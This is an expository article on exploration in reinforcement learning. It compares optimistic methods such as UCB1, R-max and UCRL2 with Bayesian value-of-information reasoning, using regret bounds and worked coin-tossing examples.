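# Optimism in the face of uncertainty versus Bayesian value of information as exploration principles

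## What problem are the two rules meant to solve?

An agent that learns from its own choices sees only the results of the actions it takes. A doctor who gives a patient the standard drug learns a little more about that drug and nothing about the new one. The agent therefore sometimes has reason to take an action it currently expects to be worse, because it may learn something from the result. Statisticians and computer scientists call this exploration, and they call taking the action that looks best now exploitation.

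Two principles differ on when exploration is worthwhile. Under *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, the agent assumes each action is as good as the data allow and chooses the one that then looks best. Under *Bayesian value of information*, the agent assigns probabilities to the possibilities and tries an uncertain action only if the expected gain from what it would learn exceeds the expected loss from trying it. The two principles often lead to the same choice, and differ mainly on actions that are probably bad but have a small chance of being very good.

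### The bandit problem and its terms

The simplest setting has two coins of unknown bias. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) describes a player who makes $n$ tosses, choosing a coin each time, and receives a dollar for every head. Only the total winnings count, not whether the player can say which coin is better, so every toss made to learn about the coins also either wins a dollar or doesn't.

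The same problem with any number of options in place of the coins is called a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each option is an *action* or *arm*, and arm $i$ has an unknown average reward $\mu_i$. In round $t$ the agent picks an arm $I_t$ and sees a reward $X_t$ from that arm only. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next arm based on the arms picked and rewards seen so far.

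A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives the agent a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves it to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Drug treatment needs this kind of model when one drug changes the patient's condition and therefore what the next drug can achieve. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, so every round offers the same arms with the same reward distributions, whatever the agent does. A bad choice in a bandit therefore reduces the reward only in that round and doesn't limit later choices.

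The agent's *prior* is its set of probabilities over possible environments before it sees data, and its *posterior* is what those probabilities become afterwards. Take an arm that either succeeds or fails, with a prior that treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the posterior mean of the success rate is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

so one failure on a fresh arm lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. In Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a survey of the field, this updating turns the bandit itself into an MDP of a second sort. The states are now the possible records of successes and failures on each arm, and the prior supplies the probability of moving from one record to the next. The success rates remain unknown, but the agent knows exactly how its own opinion may change, and can plan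 for it.

How far ahead the agent looks matters a great deal, since information is useful only if there are rounds left in which to use it. The *horizon* is the number of future rounds whose rewards the agent counts; with horizon $n$ it wants a large expected value of $X_1 + \dots + X_n$. An agent with no natural stopping point can instead multiply each later round's reward once more by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1, and maximise the expected value of

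$$X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \gamma^2 X_3 + \dots$$

If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted sum of rewards cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. As Berry (1976) remarked in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, this bound acts roughly like a horizon.

Two measures of performance remain. *Regret* is the reward that a policy loses, in one fixed environment, compared with always taking the best action there. In the notation of Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, with $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm, the expected regret over $n$ rounds is

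$$R_\mu(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t})\right].$$

If one coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 50%, each toss of the worse coin adds 0.2.

Regret has an awkward feature. The policy "always toss coin A" has no regret at all in any environment where A is the better coin, so no policy can have the lowest regret everywhere. As Berry points out, choosing the best procedure for the true success rates would require knowing them already. One response is to look for a policy whose regret stays low in every environment. The Bayesian response is to average over environments drawn from the prior $Q$, which gives the *Bayesian regret*:

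$$BR_Q(n) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim Q}\left[R_\mu(n)\right].$$

The *Bayes-optimal policy* minimizes this average. It also maximizes expected total reward under the prior, because the benchmark, always taking the best arm, is the same for every policy.

### Why the best current estimate is not enough

The obvious policy is to toss each coin once, then always toss the one with the higher average so far. Jacko traces one name for this policy, "play the favourite", to 1981 work by the statistician John Bather.

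Suppose that coin A lands heads 30% of the time and coin B 50%, and that an agent tosses each coin once and then always tosses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A's first toss is a head and B's is a tail. B's average is then 0, while A's can never fall to 0 because its first toss was a head, so the agent tosses A forever. Over 1,000 tosses, this outcome contributes about 30 heads to the expected regret, and the contribution grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

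Now suppose the first tosses make A look better than it is instead. The agent tosses A again, and A's average falls towards 0.3. If B's estimate is reasonably accurate, the agent soon moves to B. The agent keeps trying an action it overestimates until the results correct the estimate, but it doesn't try an action it underestimates, so that estimate stays wrong. This asymmetry is the main argument for optimism, because an agent that has to err about an action it hardly knows does better to overestimate it and collect more data.

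An agent that underestimates an action will still return to it if its preferred action does badly enough. With the uniform prior described above, a first tail would leave B's estimate at 1/3 rather than 0. A's estimate would approach 0.3, eventually falling below 1/3, and the agent would return to B. But a second tail would lower B's estimate to 1/4, and the agent may well then stay with A for good. A Bayesian estimate therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because the agent still looks only one round ahead.

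Jacko computed the performance of both versions exactly, for four pairs of success rates and horizons from 120 to 2,400 rounds. Their regret grew roughly linearly and varied widely from run to run, as expected if a policy commits early and sometimes to the wrong arm. Jacko uses *complete learning* to mean being sure of identifying the better arm over an infinite run, which requires trying every arm infinitely often. Under *incomplete learning*, there is a positive probability that the agent settles permanently on an inferior action. The two principles differ on whether an agent should give up reward to achieve complete learning.

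Under both rules, a bad first result is a poor reason to give up on an option. In *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, Chernoff (1967) considered a new drug set against a standard one with a known success rate, and argued that doctors should be ready to try the new drug again after it fails once. For an investigator with only vague prior knowledge, Chernoff gave two approximations of how many failures in a row should end the trial, and expected the right number to lie between them. If the standard drug works half the time and there are 10,000 patients to treat, the approximations are about 13 and 18 failures. Both grow only with the logarithm of the number of patients, so misjudging that number does little harm in that model.

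### One known action and one untested action

In a smaller example, rewards have no noise and only one thing is unknown. A known action gives a reward of 0.5 every round. With probability $p$, an untested action gives a reward of 1 every round, and otherwise it gives 0 every round. The agent can find out which by trying the untested action once.

This is a simplified version of the clinical trial that Chernoff and Berry both studied, which compares a standard treatment with an experimental one.

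The untested action has an expected reward of $p$ in the next round. If $p$ is below 0.5, an agent that goes by its best current estimate takes the known action. Doing so provides no information about the untested action, so $p$ doesn't change and the agent makes the same choice in every later round. The agent loses nothing if the untested action's reward is 0, but if it is 1, the regret is 0.5 per round, or $0.5n$ over $n$ rounds. Averaging over the prior gives a Bayesian regret of $0.5pn$.

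An optimistic agent tries the untested action in the first round whenever $p$ is above zero, regardless of the horizon's length, because a reward of 1 is consistent with everything it has seen and is higher than the known action's 0.5. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps choosing that action. If it is 0, the agent switches permanently to the known action, having lost 0.5 in one round.

An agent that reasons by value of information considers both $p$ and the number of rounds left. When $p$ is below 0.5, a trial lowers the expected reward now by $0.5 - p$ but gives a chance $p$ of gaining an extra 0.5 in each later round. The agent tries the action if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. Even a small $p$ can justify a trial when many rounds remain, but the agent declines when few remain or $p$ is very close to zero. It then keeps declining, because waiting brings no new evidence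 and leaves fewer rounds in which to benefit from a discovery.

Berry describes the same structure in the noisy version. An optimal policy first gathers information on the experimental treatment, then uses the standard treatment for all remaining patients. The first stage may last the whole trial, or it may be empty, so that nobody receives the experimental treatment. Berry also stresses that the experimental treatment can be the right choice even when its expected success rate is lower than the standard treatment's, provided there is some probability that it is better. Bayesian reasoning therefore has no general bias against doubtful actions, and whether it recommends one depends on the numbers.

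In this example, a disappointing trial loses half a unit of reward and has no later effect. This favors optimism, because in an MDP a bad action can also change the state and so reduce later rewards.

### Thompson, Robbins and the three schools

The problem is older than either principle in its present form. Thompson came to it from research planning at Yale's pathology department, and held that even a handful of observations may properly guide an action that cannot wait for more. *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) proposes using a treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the better one. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) gives the reason that only this proportion equalises the risk of assigning someone to the first treatment when it is the worse one and the risk of assigning someone to the second when that is the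 worse one.

Thompson also built a crude machine to run the rule, a cardboard box in which shuffled bearing balls lined up in random order. He tested it with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time. In four runs of 40 trials each, the treatment that always failed received 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials. Even when he deliberately started the procedure from misleading results, it shifted to the better treatment. The rule, now called Thompson sampling, explores by chance. A doubtful treatment keeps getting some trials because it still has some probability of being the best.

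Robbins apparently did not know of this work. He first examined a rule that uses only the result of the last toss, keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most about 17 cents per toss compared with always using the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents. But the rule never settles on one coin, and if the coins land heads 30% and 50% of the time, it uses the worse one for about 42% of tosses.

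Robbins's second rule does settle on the better coin. The agent tosses the coin with the higher average so far, except on a fixed schedule of increasingly rare rounds when it must toss a particular coin, for example one coin on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the other on rounds 2, 20, 200 and so on. Because the forced tosses never stop, any underestimate of a coin is eventually corrected. Because they become so rare, the winnings lost to them, averaged over all rounds, shrink to zero, and the agent's average winnings approach those of the better coin. The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens.

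A Bayesian treatment followed in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations* (Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, 1956), which gives the optimal policy for the case with one known arm. In Lattimore's summary, the player computes an index for the unknown arm from its posterior and the number of rounds left, plays that arm while the index exceeds the known arm's return, and then switches to the known arm permanently. The Gittins index, published in the 1970s, extends the idea to many unknown arms under discounting.

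From this early work Jacko distinguishes three schools, each with its own goal. Donald Berry's school works mainly with a finite horizon. It begins with Berry's *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, where the aim is to maximize the expected number of successes from $n$ selections. John Gittins's school, which starts with a 1974 paper by Gittins and Jones, aims to maximize expected discounted reward over an infinite future. Herbert Robbins's school, which Jacko dates from a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Robbins, also considers an infinite future but without discounting. *Sequential choice from several populations* (Katehakis and Robbins, 1995) states the aim as maximizing the expected sum of outcomes in the long run.

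These goals give learning different priorities. On Jacko's account, the Robbins school puts complete learning first and treats how an agent attains it as secondary. The Berry and Gittins schools trade learning against reward, and the horizon or the discount factor sets the rate. Modern optimism grew out of the Robbins school, where Lai and Robbins introduced the term "upper confidence bound" for the inflated estimate behind the UCB algorithm. Value-of-information reasoning belongs to the other two schools. In the example of the untested action, an agent with the Robbins school's goal must eventually try the action however small $p$ is, while an agent with Berry's or Gittins's goal can have good reason never to try it.

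## How does optimism make an agent try what it would otherwise reject?

Optimism was easy to apply to the untested action because a single trial showed whether its reward was 1 or 0. When rewards are noisy, no number of trials reveals an action's true average with certainty. A coin that has landed tails ten times in a row could still be the better coin. An agent that assumes each action is "as good as the data allow" therefore needs a cut-off above the action's observed average, beyond which it treats higher true averages as ruled out. Optimistic algorithms use a confidence bound to set that cut-off.

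### The upper confidence bound

Lai and Robbins's original version of the inflated estimate was hard to compute, because it used the entire sequence of rewards from an arm. In 1995 Agrawal found versions that need only the arm's total reward. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted one of these into a rule they named UCB1. The agent plays each arm once. From then on, if it has played $t$ rounds in all, and arm $i$ has an average reward of $\bar{x}_i$ over $s_i$ trials, it plays the arm with the highest index

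$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{s_i}}.$$

The square root is the *exploration bonus*. It rises slowly when the agent is not trying the arm, because $t$ increases while $s_i$ stays the same, and it falls when the agent tries the arm again.

The formula comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. For $s$ rewards between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$,

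$$P(\mu \ge \bar{x} + c) \le e^{-2sc^2}.$$

To get a bonus from this bound, one picks an acceptable risk of underestimating the arm and solves for $c$. Auer and colleagues use a risk of $t^{-4}$. Setting $e^{-2sc^2} = t^{-4}$ gives the bonus $c = \sqrt{2 \ln t / s}$. By round 10, the risk for any given number of trials is at most one in 10,000. The derivation needs no prior over the arms, only the range of the rewards and the assumption that an arm's mean stays the same whatever has happened so far.

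The risk has to keep falling because, with a fixed risk of, say, 5%, the bonus of a neglected arm would stay constant, and the agent might never retry an arm that started badly enough. With $\ln t$ in the formula, the index of a neglected arm grows without limit, so the agent always tries it again. UCB1 therefore achieves what Jacko calls complete learning.

In the earlier unlucky start, coin A landed heads and coin B landed tails, so an agent that goes by the averages alone never tosses B again. Under UCB1, if A's next two tosses are tails, the run goes as follows.

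| Tosses so far | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | A, tail |
| 3 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A, tail |
| 4 | 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | B |

The agent learns nothing about B between the second toss and the fourth, so B's average stays at zero. B gets its second toss because its bonus has grown while A's index has fallen. A's tails only made this happen sooner; if A had landed heads every time, the agent would still have returned to B on the seventh toss.

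### How often the agent tries an inferior action

UCB1 keeps returning to every arm, but a short proof shows that it doesn't waste a lot of reward. The *gap* $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and arm $i$, and $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the agent plays arm $i$ in $n$ rounds. Each play of arm $i$ loses $\Delta_i$ on average, so the regret is the sum of $\Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]$ over the inferior arms. Bounding the expected number of times the agent plays each inferior arm is therefore enough to bound the regret.

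Suppose the agent plays an inferior arm $i$. Its index must then have been at least as high as the best arm's index, which requires at least one of these conditions:

- the best arm has done so badly that even its index is no higher than its true mean;
- arm $i$ has done so well that its average exceeds its true mean by at least the bonus;
- arm $i$'s bonus is still more than half the gap.

If none of these conditions held, arm $i$'s index would be below $\mu_i$ plus twice its bonus. It would therefore be below $\mu^*$ and so below the best arm's index, and the agent would not have chosen arm $i$.

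The two kinds of misleading luck each have probability at most $t^{-4}$ for given numbers of trials. Summed over all rounds and all possible numbers of trials, they account for at most $\pi^2/3$ plays, about 3.3, however long the run. The condition on the bonus fails once the arm has had $8 \ln n / \Delta_i^2$ trials. So

$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] \le \frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

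Over $n$ rounds, the agent tries an inferior arm about $(\ln n)/\Delta^2$ times, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's, so regret grows logarithmically with $n$. This bound on regret holds for every $n$, whereas Lai and Robbins had proved logarithmic regret for their policies only in the limit of very long runs.

Could a cleverer rule get away with fewer trials? Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that the logarithm is unavoidable. Under mild conditions on the reward distributions, the number of plays of an inferior arm $i$ satisfies, for large $n$,

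$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] \ge \frac{\ln n}{D(p_i \| p^*)},$$

where $p_i$ and $p^*$ are the reward distributions of arm $i$ and the best arm. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one reward from arm $i$ provides, on average, that it did not come from the best arm's distribution. To exclude policies such as "always toss coin A", the bound applies only to *consistent* learners, which, as *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) roughly puts it, have small regret in the long run in every environment of the class considered.

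A rough argument explains the logarithm. It uses a second environment, identical to the first except that arm $i$ is slightly better than the first environment's best arm. An agent that wrongly abandons arm $i$ in the second environment has regret proportional to $n$, so to keep its expected regret small, it can make that error only with probability of about $1/n$. After $T$ trials of arm $i$, the chance that results from the second environment look like those from the first is about $e^{-DT}$. Bringing that down to $1/n$ takes $T = \ln n / D$ trials. Any agent that wants small regret in every environment must gather this much evidence against an arm before abandoning it.

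For the coins with rates of 30% and 50%, $D$ is about 0.082. The table shows three calculations of how many times the agent tosses the worse coin. The UCB1 column assumes that both averages equal the coins' true rates, so the agent keeps the two indices about equal. The last column is only the leading term of a bound for very long runs, so its early entries are only a guide.

| Total tosses | Worse coin under UCB1 | Proved maximum for UCB1 | Lai-Robbins minimum |
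|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 | 1,386 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 1,846 | 112 |
| 100,000 | 497 | 2,307 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 656 | 2,767 | 168 |

At 1,000 tosses the proved maximum is larger than the number of tosses, so it is useless. The proof is loose because it allows for both coins misleading the agent at once. Still, the growth is as slow as the theorem implies. At 10,000 tosses UCB1 loses about 62 heads by tossing the worse coin, while the agent that goes by averages loses an expected 300 from the one unlucky start described earlier alone. Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated policy, UCB2, which plays arms in increasingly long blocks. Its leading constant can be made arbitrarily close to $1/(2\Delta_i^2)$, which is 12.5 for these coins against Lai and Robbins's 12.2, but a fixed extra term in the bound grows as the constant gets closer.

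These bounds grow without limit as the gap shrinks. With 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.001, the formula $8 \ln n/\Delta$ allows a regret of more than 70,000, although an agent that chose wrongly every time would lose only 10. A tiny gap makes the better arm hard to identify, but it also means that choosing the wrong arm loses little. For two arms, the worst case is a gap near 0.086, where the formula and the loss from always choosing wrongly both give about 860. Repeating the calculation for $K$ arms gives a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{Kn \ln n}$, and no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{Kn}$. Lattimore (2015), in *Optimally Confident UCB*, chose the confidence level more carefully and obtained a single algorithm with the best possible order both for a given gap and in the worst case over gaps.

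### R-max: modelling the unknown as perfect

In an MDP, a bonus on the immediate reward is not enough, because the action worth trying may be several moves away and the agent has to plan a route to it. Writers on reinforcement learning had long recommended optimistic starting values for this, as a heuristic that usually worked. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave a formal justification for the heuristic in *R-max*.

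Their algorithm needs an upper limit $R_{\max}$ on the reward per step and a planning length $T$ long enough that the optimal policy's average reward over $T$ steps is within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run value. It also needs a threshold $m$, the number of times the agent must take an action in a state before it treats its data on that state and action as reliable.

1. It marks every state-action pair as unknown. In its model, an unknown pair pays $R_{\max}$ and leads with certainty to an imaginary state, where every action pays $R_{\max}$ for ever.
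2. From its current state, it computes the $T$-step plan that earns the most in this model.
3. It carries out the plan in the real environment and records where each action leads. It stops early if some pair reaches $m$ visits.
4. It marks any pair with $m$ visits as known, replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

Rewards in this version are deterministic, so the agent records a pair's true immediate reward after one visit. But the model keeps predicting a reward of $R_{\max}$ on every later step until the agent has visited the pair $m$ times.

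The agent always carries out the best plan for an overly optimistic model, without separately deciding whether to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz's central lemma shows that, for any tolerance $\alpha$, this plan either earns an average reward within $\alpha$ of the best achievable over the next $T$ steps, or reaches an unknown state-action pair with probability at least $\alpha / R_{\max}$.

To see why, assume first that the agent's model of the known pairs is exact. The model then differs from reality only by overvaluing unknown pairs, so the plan's value in the model is at least the true optimum. Model and reality agree on every path that avoids unknown pairs. The plan's true value can therefore fall below its value in the model only because of paths that reach an unknown pair, and the average shortfall is at most $R_{\max}$ times the probability of such a path. If that probability is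 below $\alpha / R_{\max}$, the plan's true value is less than $\alpha$ below the optimum. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, a plan that falls more than 0.05 short of the optimum has at least a 5% chance of reaching an unknown pair.

Each of the $S \times A$ pairs can be visited as an unknown pair at most $m$ times, so the agent can't keep choosing disappointing plans forever. In practice it only has estimates of the known pairs' transition probabilities, but if each estimate is within $\varepsilon/(S T R_{\max})$ of the truth, the average reward of any $T$-step plan is off by at most $\varepsilon$. By the theorem, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent attains an expected average reward within $2\varepsilon$ of the best achievable by policies whose average reward settles within $T$ steps. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in $S$, $A$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$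 and $1/\delta$.

Later writers call guarantees of this kind *PAC-MDP*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it performs within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the true MDP on all but a polynomial number of steps. The polynomial may depend on the numbers of states and actions, on $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and on how far ahead the agent looks, which is $T$ here and $1/(1-\gamma)$ under discounting. The definition limits the number of bad steps, but not when they occur or how bad each one is.

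A polynomial bound can also be very large. The threshold in the proof is at least $(4STR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$. With 10 states, a planning length of 100, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 64 trillion visits to each pair. Anyone who runs R-max has to choose a far smaller $m$, for which this proof gives no guarantee. The theorem is better read as an argument that planning in an over-generous model leads to efficient learning without a separate instruction to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that the agent must be able to revisit a state often enough to compare its actions there, a condition that fails when mistakes are permanent.

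### UCRL2: choosing among plausible environments

R-max assumes a state-action pair has the maximum possible value until the agent has tried it $m$ times, then uses the estimates from the data without adjusting for uncertainty. If $m$ is 1,000, the first 999 visits leave the optimistic assumption unchanged. UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), narrows its confidence intervals for a pair gradually as visits accumulate, as UCB1 does for an arm.

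The agent keeps an estimated reward $\hat{r}(s,a)$ and estimated transition probabilities $\hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for every pair. Around each estimate it draws a confidence region that shrinks with the number of visits $N(s,a)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, an MDP counts as plausible at time $t$ if, for every pair, its rewards $\tilde{r}$ and transition probabilities $\tilde{p}$ satisfy

$$|\tilde{r} - \hat{r}| \le \sqrt{\frac{7 \log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}, \qquad \|\tilde{p} - \hat{p}\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{14 S \log(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

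The leftmost expression in the second condition is the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. The true MDP lies in the plausible set with high probability, and the agent looks for the plausible MDP and policy that together give the highest long-run average reward. It can do this efficiently by treating the choice of MDP as part of the action. For each state-action pair, it shifts as much probability as the plausible set allows to the most valuable next state, taking it from the least valuable ones.

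Early on, the confidence region allows very optimistic assumptions. With 10 states, 4 actions, $t = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent may assume that an action in a given state leads straight to the best state until it has tried that action in that state about 475 times. The agent follows each policy until it has doubled the number of visits to some state-action pair, then computes a new one. Replanning constantly would waste computation, and switching policies too often would keep the agent from carrying out any long plan.

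Jaksch and colleagues measure the regret against the optimal policy's long-run average reward, and their bound depends on the MDP's *diameter*

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to get from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under policy } \pi\right],$$

the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, by the fastest policy for that journey. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

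$$34 \, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

The diameter $D$ appears because a mistake about where an action leads can reduce reward by as much as the difference in value between two states, and that difference is at most $D$. An agent in state $y$ can reach any state $x$ in at most $D$ steps on average, giving up at most 1 unit of reward per step, and then continue as if it had started in $x$. So $y$ is worth at least the value of $x$ minus $D$. An error in the transition probabilities therefore reduces reward by at most the size of the error times about $D$, and adding up these losses as the errors shrink over the run produces the square root of $T$.

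No algorithm can avoid some dependence on travel time. Jaksch and colleagues construct MDPs in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Their upper bound exceeds this by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$, apart from constants and logarithms. It also improves on R-max, whose guarantee translates into a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best. But the constants are again large, and with 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound drops below the trivial regret of 1 per step only after about a billion steps. If the agent can reach a state from which it can't return, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

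### The tightest bounds so far

Later work has closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. It replaces the diameter $D$ with the *bias span* $H$, the largest difference in an optimal agent's total reward between any two starting states. $H$ is at most $D$, by the travel argument above, and can be far smaller. In a long corridor where every step gives the same reward, for example, the diameter is the corridor's length but the bias span is zero.

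The best possible leading term of the regret is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to logarithms. Several algorithms now attain it, but they differ in their *burn-in*, the number of steps before that rate applies. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) compares its algorithm, FOCUS, with Boone and Zhang's 2024 algorithm, which had been the only one that both attained this rate and was practical to compute. Boone and Zhang's algorithm has a burn-in of $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is about $10^{62}$ for a span of $H = 10$, $S = 10$ states and $A = 4$ actions. The burn-in of FOCUS is $H^2S^3A$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 400,000 in the same example.

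FOCUS is closer in form to UCB1 than to UCRL2 because it adds a bonus to the value of each action instead of searching over plausible environments. The bonus is smaller where the outcomes vary little. FOCUS also limits optimism by capping how much better any state may look than the worst state. If the agent knows $H$ in advance and sets the cap to match, the burn-in falls to $HS^3A$, or 40,000 steps in the example. Zamir and colleagues prove that part of this advantage is unavoidable. In some environments, an agent that doesn't know $H$ must incur extra regret that grows with roughly the square of $H$, while the extra regret of an agent that knows $H$ grows only in proportion to $H$. Knowing $H$ therefore helps even a method that uses no prior over environments. In deterministic MDPs, the regret of FOCUS with a known span hardly grows with $T$.

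*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already removed the burn-in for problems that restart after a fixed number of steps. Its regret matches the worst-case lower bound for any number of restarts.

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* derives a counterpart of Lai and Robbins's result for MDPs of finite diameter, giving the smallest regret that a consistent learner can have in a given environment. This problem had been open for decades. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies how to attain that regret.

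### What it takes to rule an action out

The algorithms differ in how final a rejection is. Under UCB1 it is never final, because $\ln t$ keeps growing, so evidence that was enough to set an arm aside at round 1,000 is no longer enough at round 1,000,000. UCRL2's confidence regions also widen slowly for state-action pairs that the agent neglects. R-max stops updating its estimates for a pair after $m$ visits, so if those visits were misleading, it may settle on an inferior policy permanently. The failure probability $\delta$ in its guarantee accounts for this risk.

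In all of these methods, the agent stops trying an action once it has enough evidence about it, regardless of the expected loss from one more trial. Very bad actions get fewer trials only because they are easier to recognise. Under the bound for UCB1, an arm whose mean reward is twice as far below the best arm's gets about a quarter as many trials.

An R-max agent can still reject an unknown action if reaching it means giving up too much known reward. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step where it is, and the nearest unknown state-action pair is 20 steps away through states that give no reward. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and a planning length of 100 steps, exploring would average at most 0.8 per step, so the agent stays. With a planning length of 1,000, the average could reach 0.98, so it explores. The agent compares the reward it would certainly give up on the way with the best possible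 result, and it would make the same choice whether that result had a probability of 99% or one in a million.

UCB1's choice doesn't depend on how many rounds are left either. In the run with the two coins, the agent chose B for the fifth toss, when A's average was 1/3 and B's was 0. It would have chosen B even if that toss had been the last, with no later toss in which to use what it learned.

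## How does a Bayesian work out what a trial is worth?

To avoid trials that come too late to be useful, like UCB1's last toss, an agent has to estimate how a trial's result would change its later choices, and how much extra reward the change would bring. A Bayesian agent can calculate both from its prior.

### Free information

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked what a construction company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid for a contract. It should pay the profit it expects if it sees the rival bid before setting its own, minus the profit it expects if it bids without seeing it. If nothing the spy could reveal would change the company's bid, the spy's report is worth nothing. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) follows Howard in tying the value of information to its use in a particular decision.

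Suppose an agent has to choose an action $a$ with uncertain utility $U(a)$, and can first observe a result $e$. The *value of information* is

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_e P(e) \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid e] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

This can't be negative. Let $a^*$ be the action the agent would choose without the observation. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result:

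$$\mathbb{E}[U(a^*)] = \sum_e P(e)\, \mathbb{E}[U(a^*) \mid e].$$

After any result, the best action is at least as good as $a^*$, because the agent can still choose $a^*$. Replacing $a^*$ with the best action in each term therefore cannot lower the sum. The value is zero if $a^*$ remains a best choice after every possible result, and positive otherwise.

I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), several people had anticipated Good's answer. Frank Ramsey left a similar proof in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

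The theorem is about expected value, so a particular observation can still do harm. A lucky run of heads from the worse coin may lead an agent to abandon the better one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, distinguish between the actual gain from a piece of information and the gain the agent expects, whether before or after reading it. Ignoring the information's price, only the expected gains are guaranteed not to be negative.

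The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action, and that making the observation does not change the situation. Skyrms, who sets out these assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the last one with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it is already spent when he needs it.

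Good's result also depends on how the agent evaluates its options. It fails in some decision theories that treat an agent's own choice as evidence about the world. It can also fail for an agent that has a set of priors and judges each option by its lowest expected value across them. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) traces the second failure to whether the agent may ignore what it observes. Free information can have negative value if the agent must act on it.

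A more ordinary difficulty for an exploring agent is that each observation uses up a round. In an MDP, making an observation can also change the state, as lighting the match did.

### When a trial pays

In the running example, the known action gives 0.5 every round, and the untested action gives 1 every round with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $n$ rounds remain, including the current one, and $p$ is below 0.5. A trial costs $0.5 - p$ now and has a probability $p$ of gaining 0.5 in each of the $n-1$ later rounds, so the information is worth $0.5p(n-1)$. The trial pays if

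$$0.5p(n-1) > 0.5 - p, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad n > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

An action with a 1% chance of being good is worth trying if more than 99 rounds remain, and one with a 0.1% chance if more than 999 remain.

With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 rounds, the agent expects 500 units of reward if it never tries the action. It would expect 505 if it were told the truth without needing a trial. If it tries the action to find out, it expects about 504.5, so it still gets most of the benefit of being told. The difference arises because the trial fails 99% of the time, and each failure loses half a unit.

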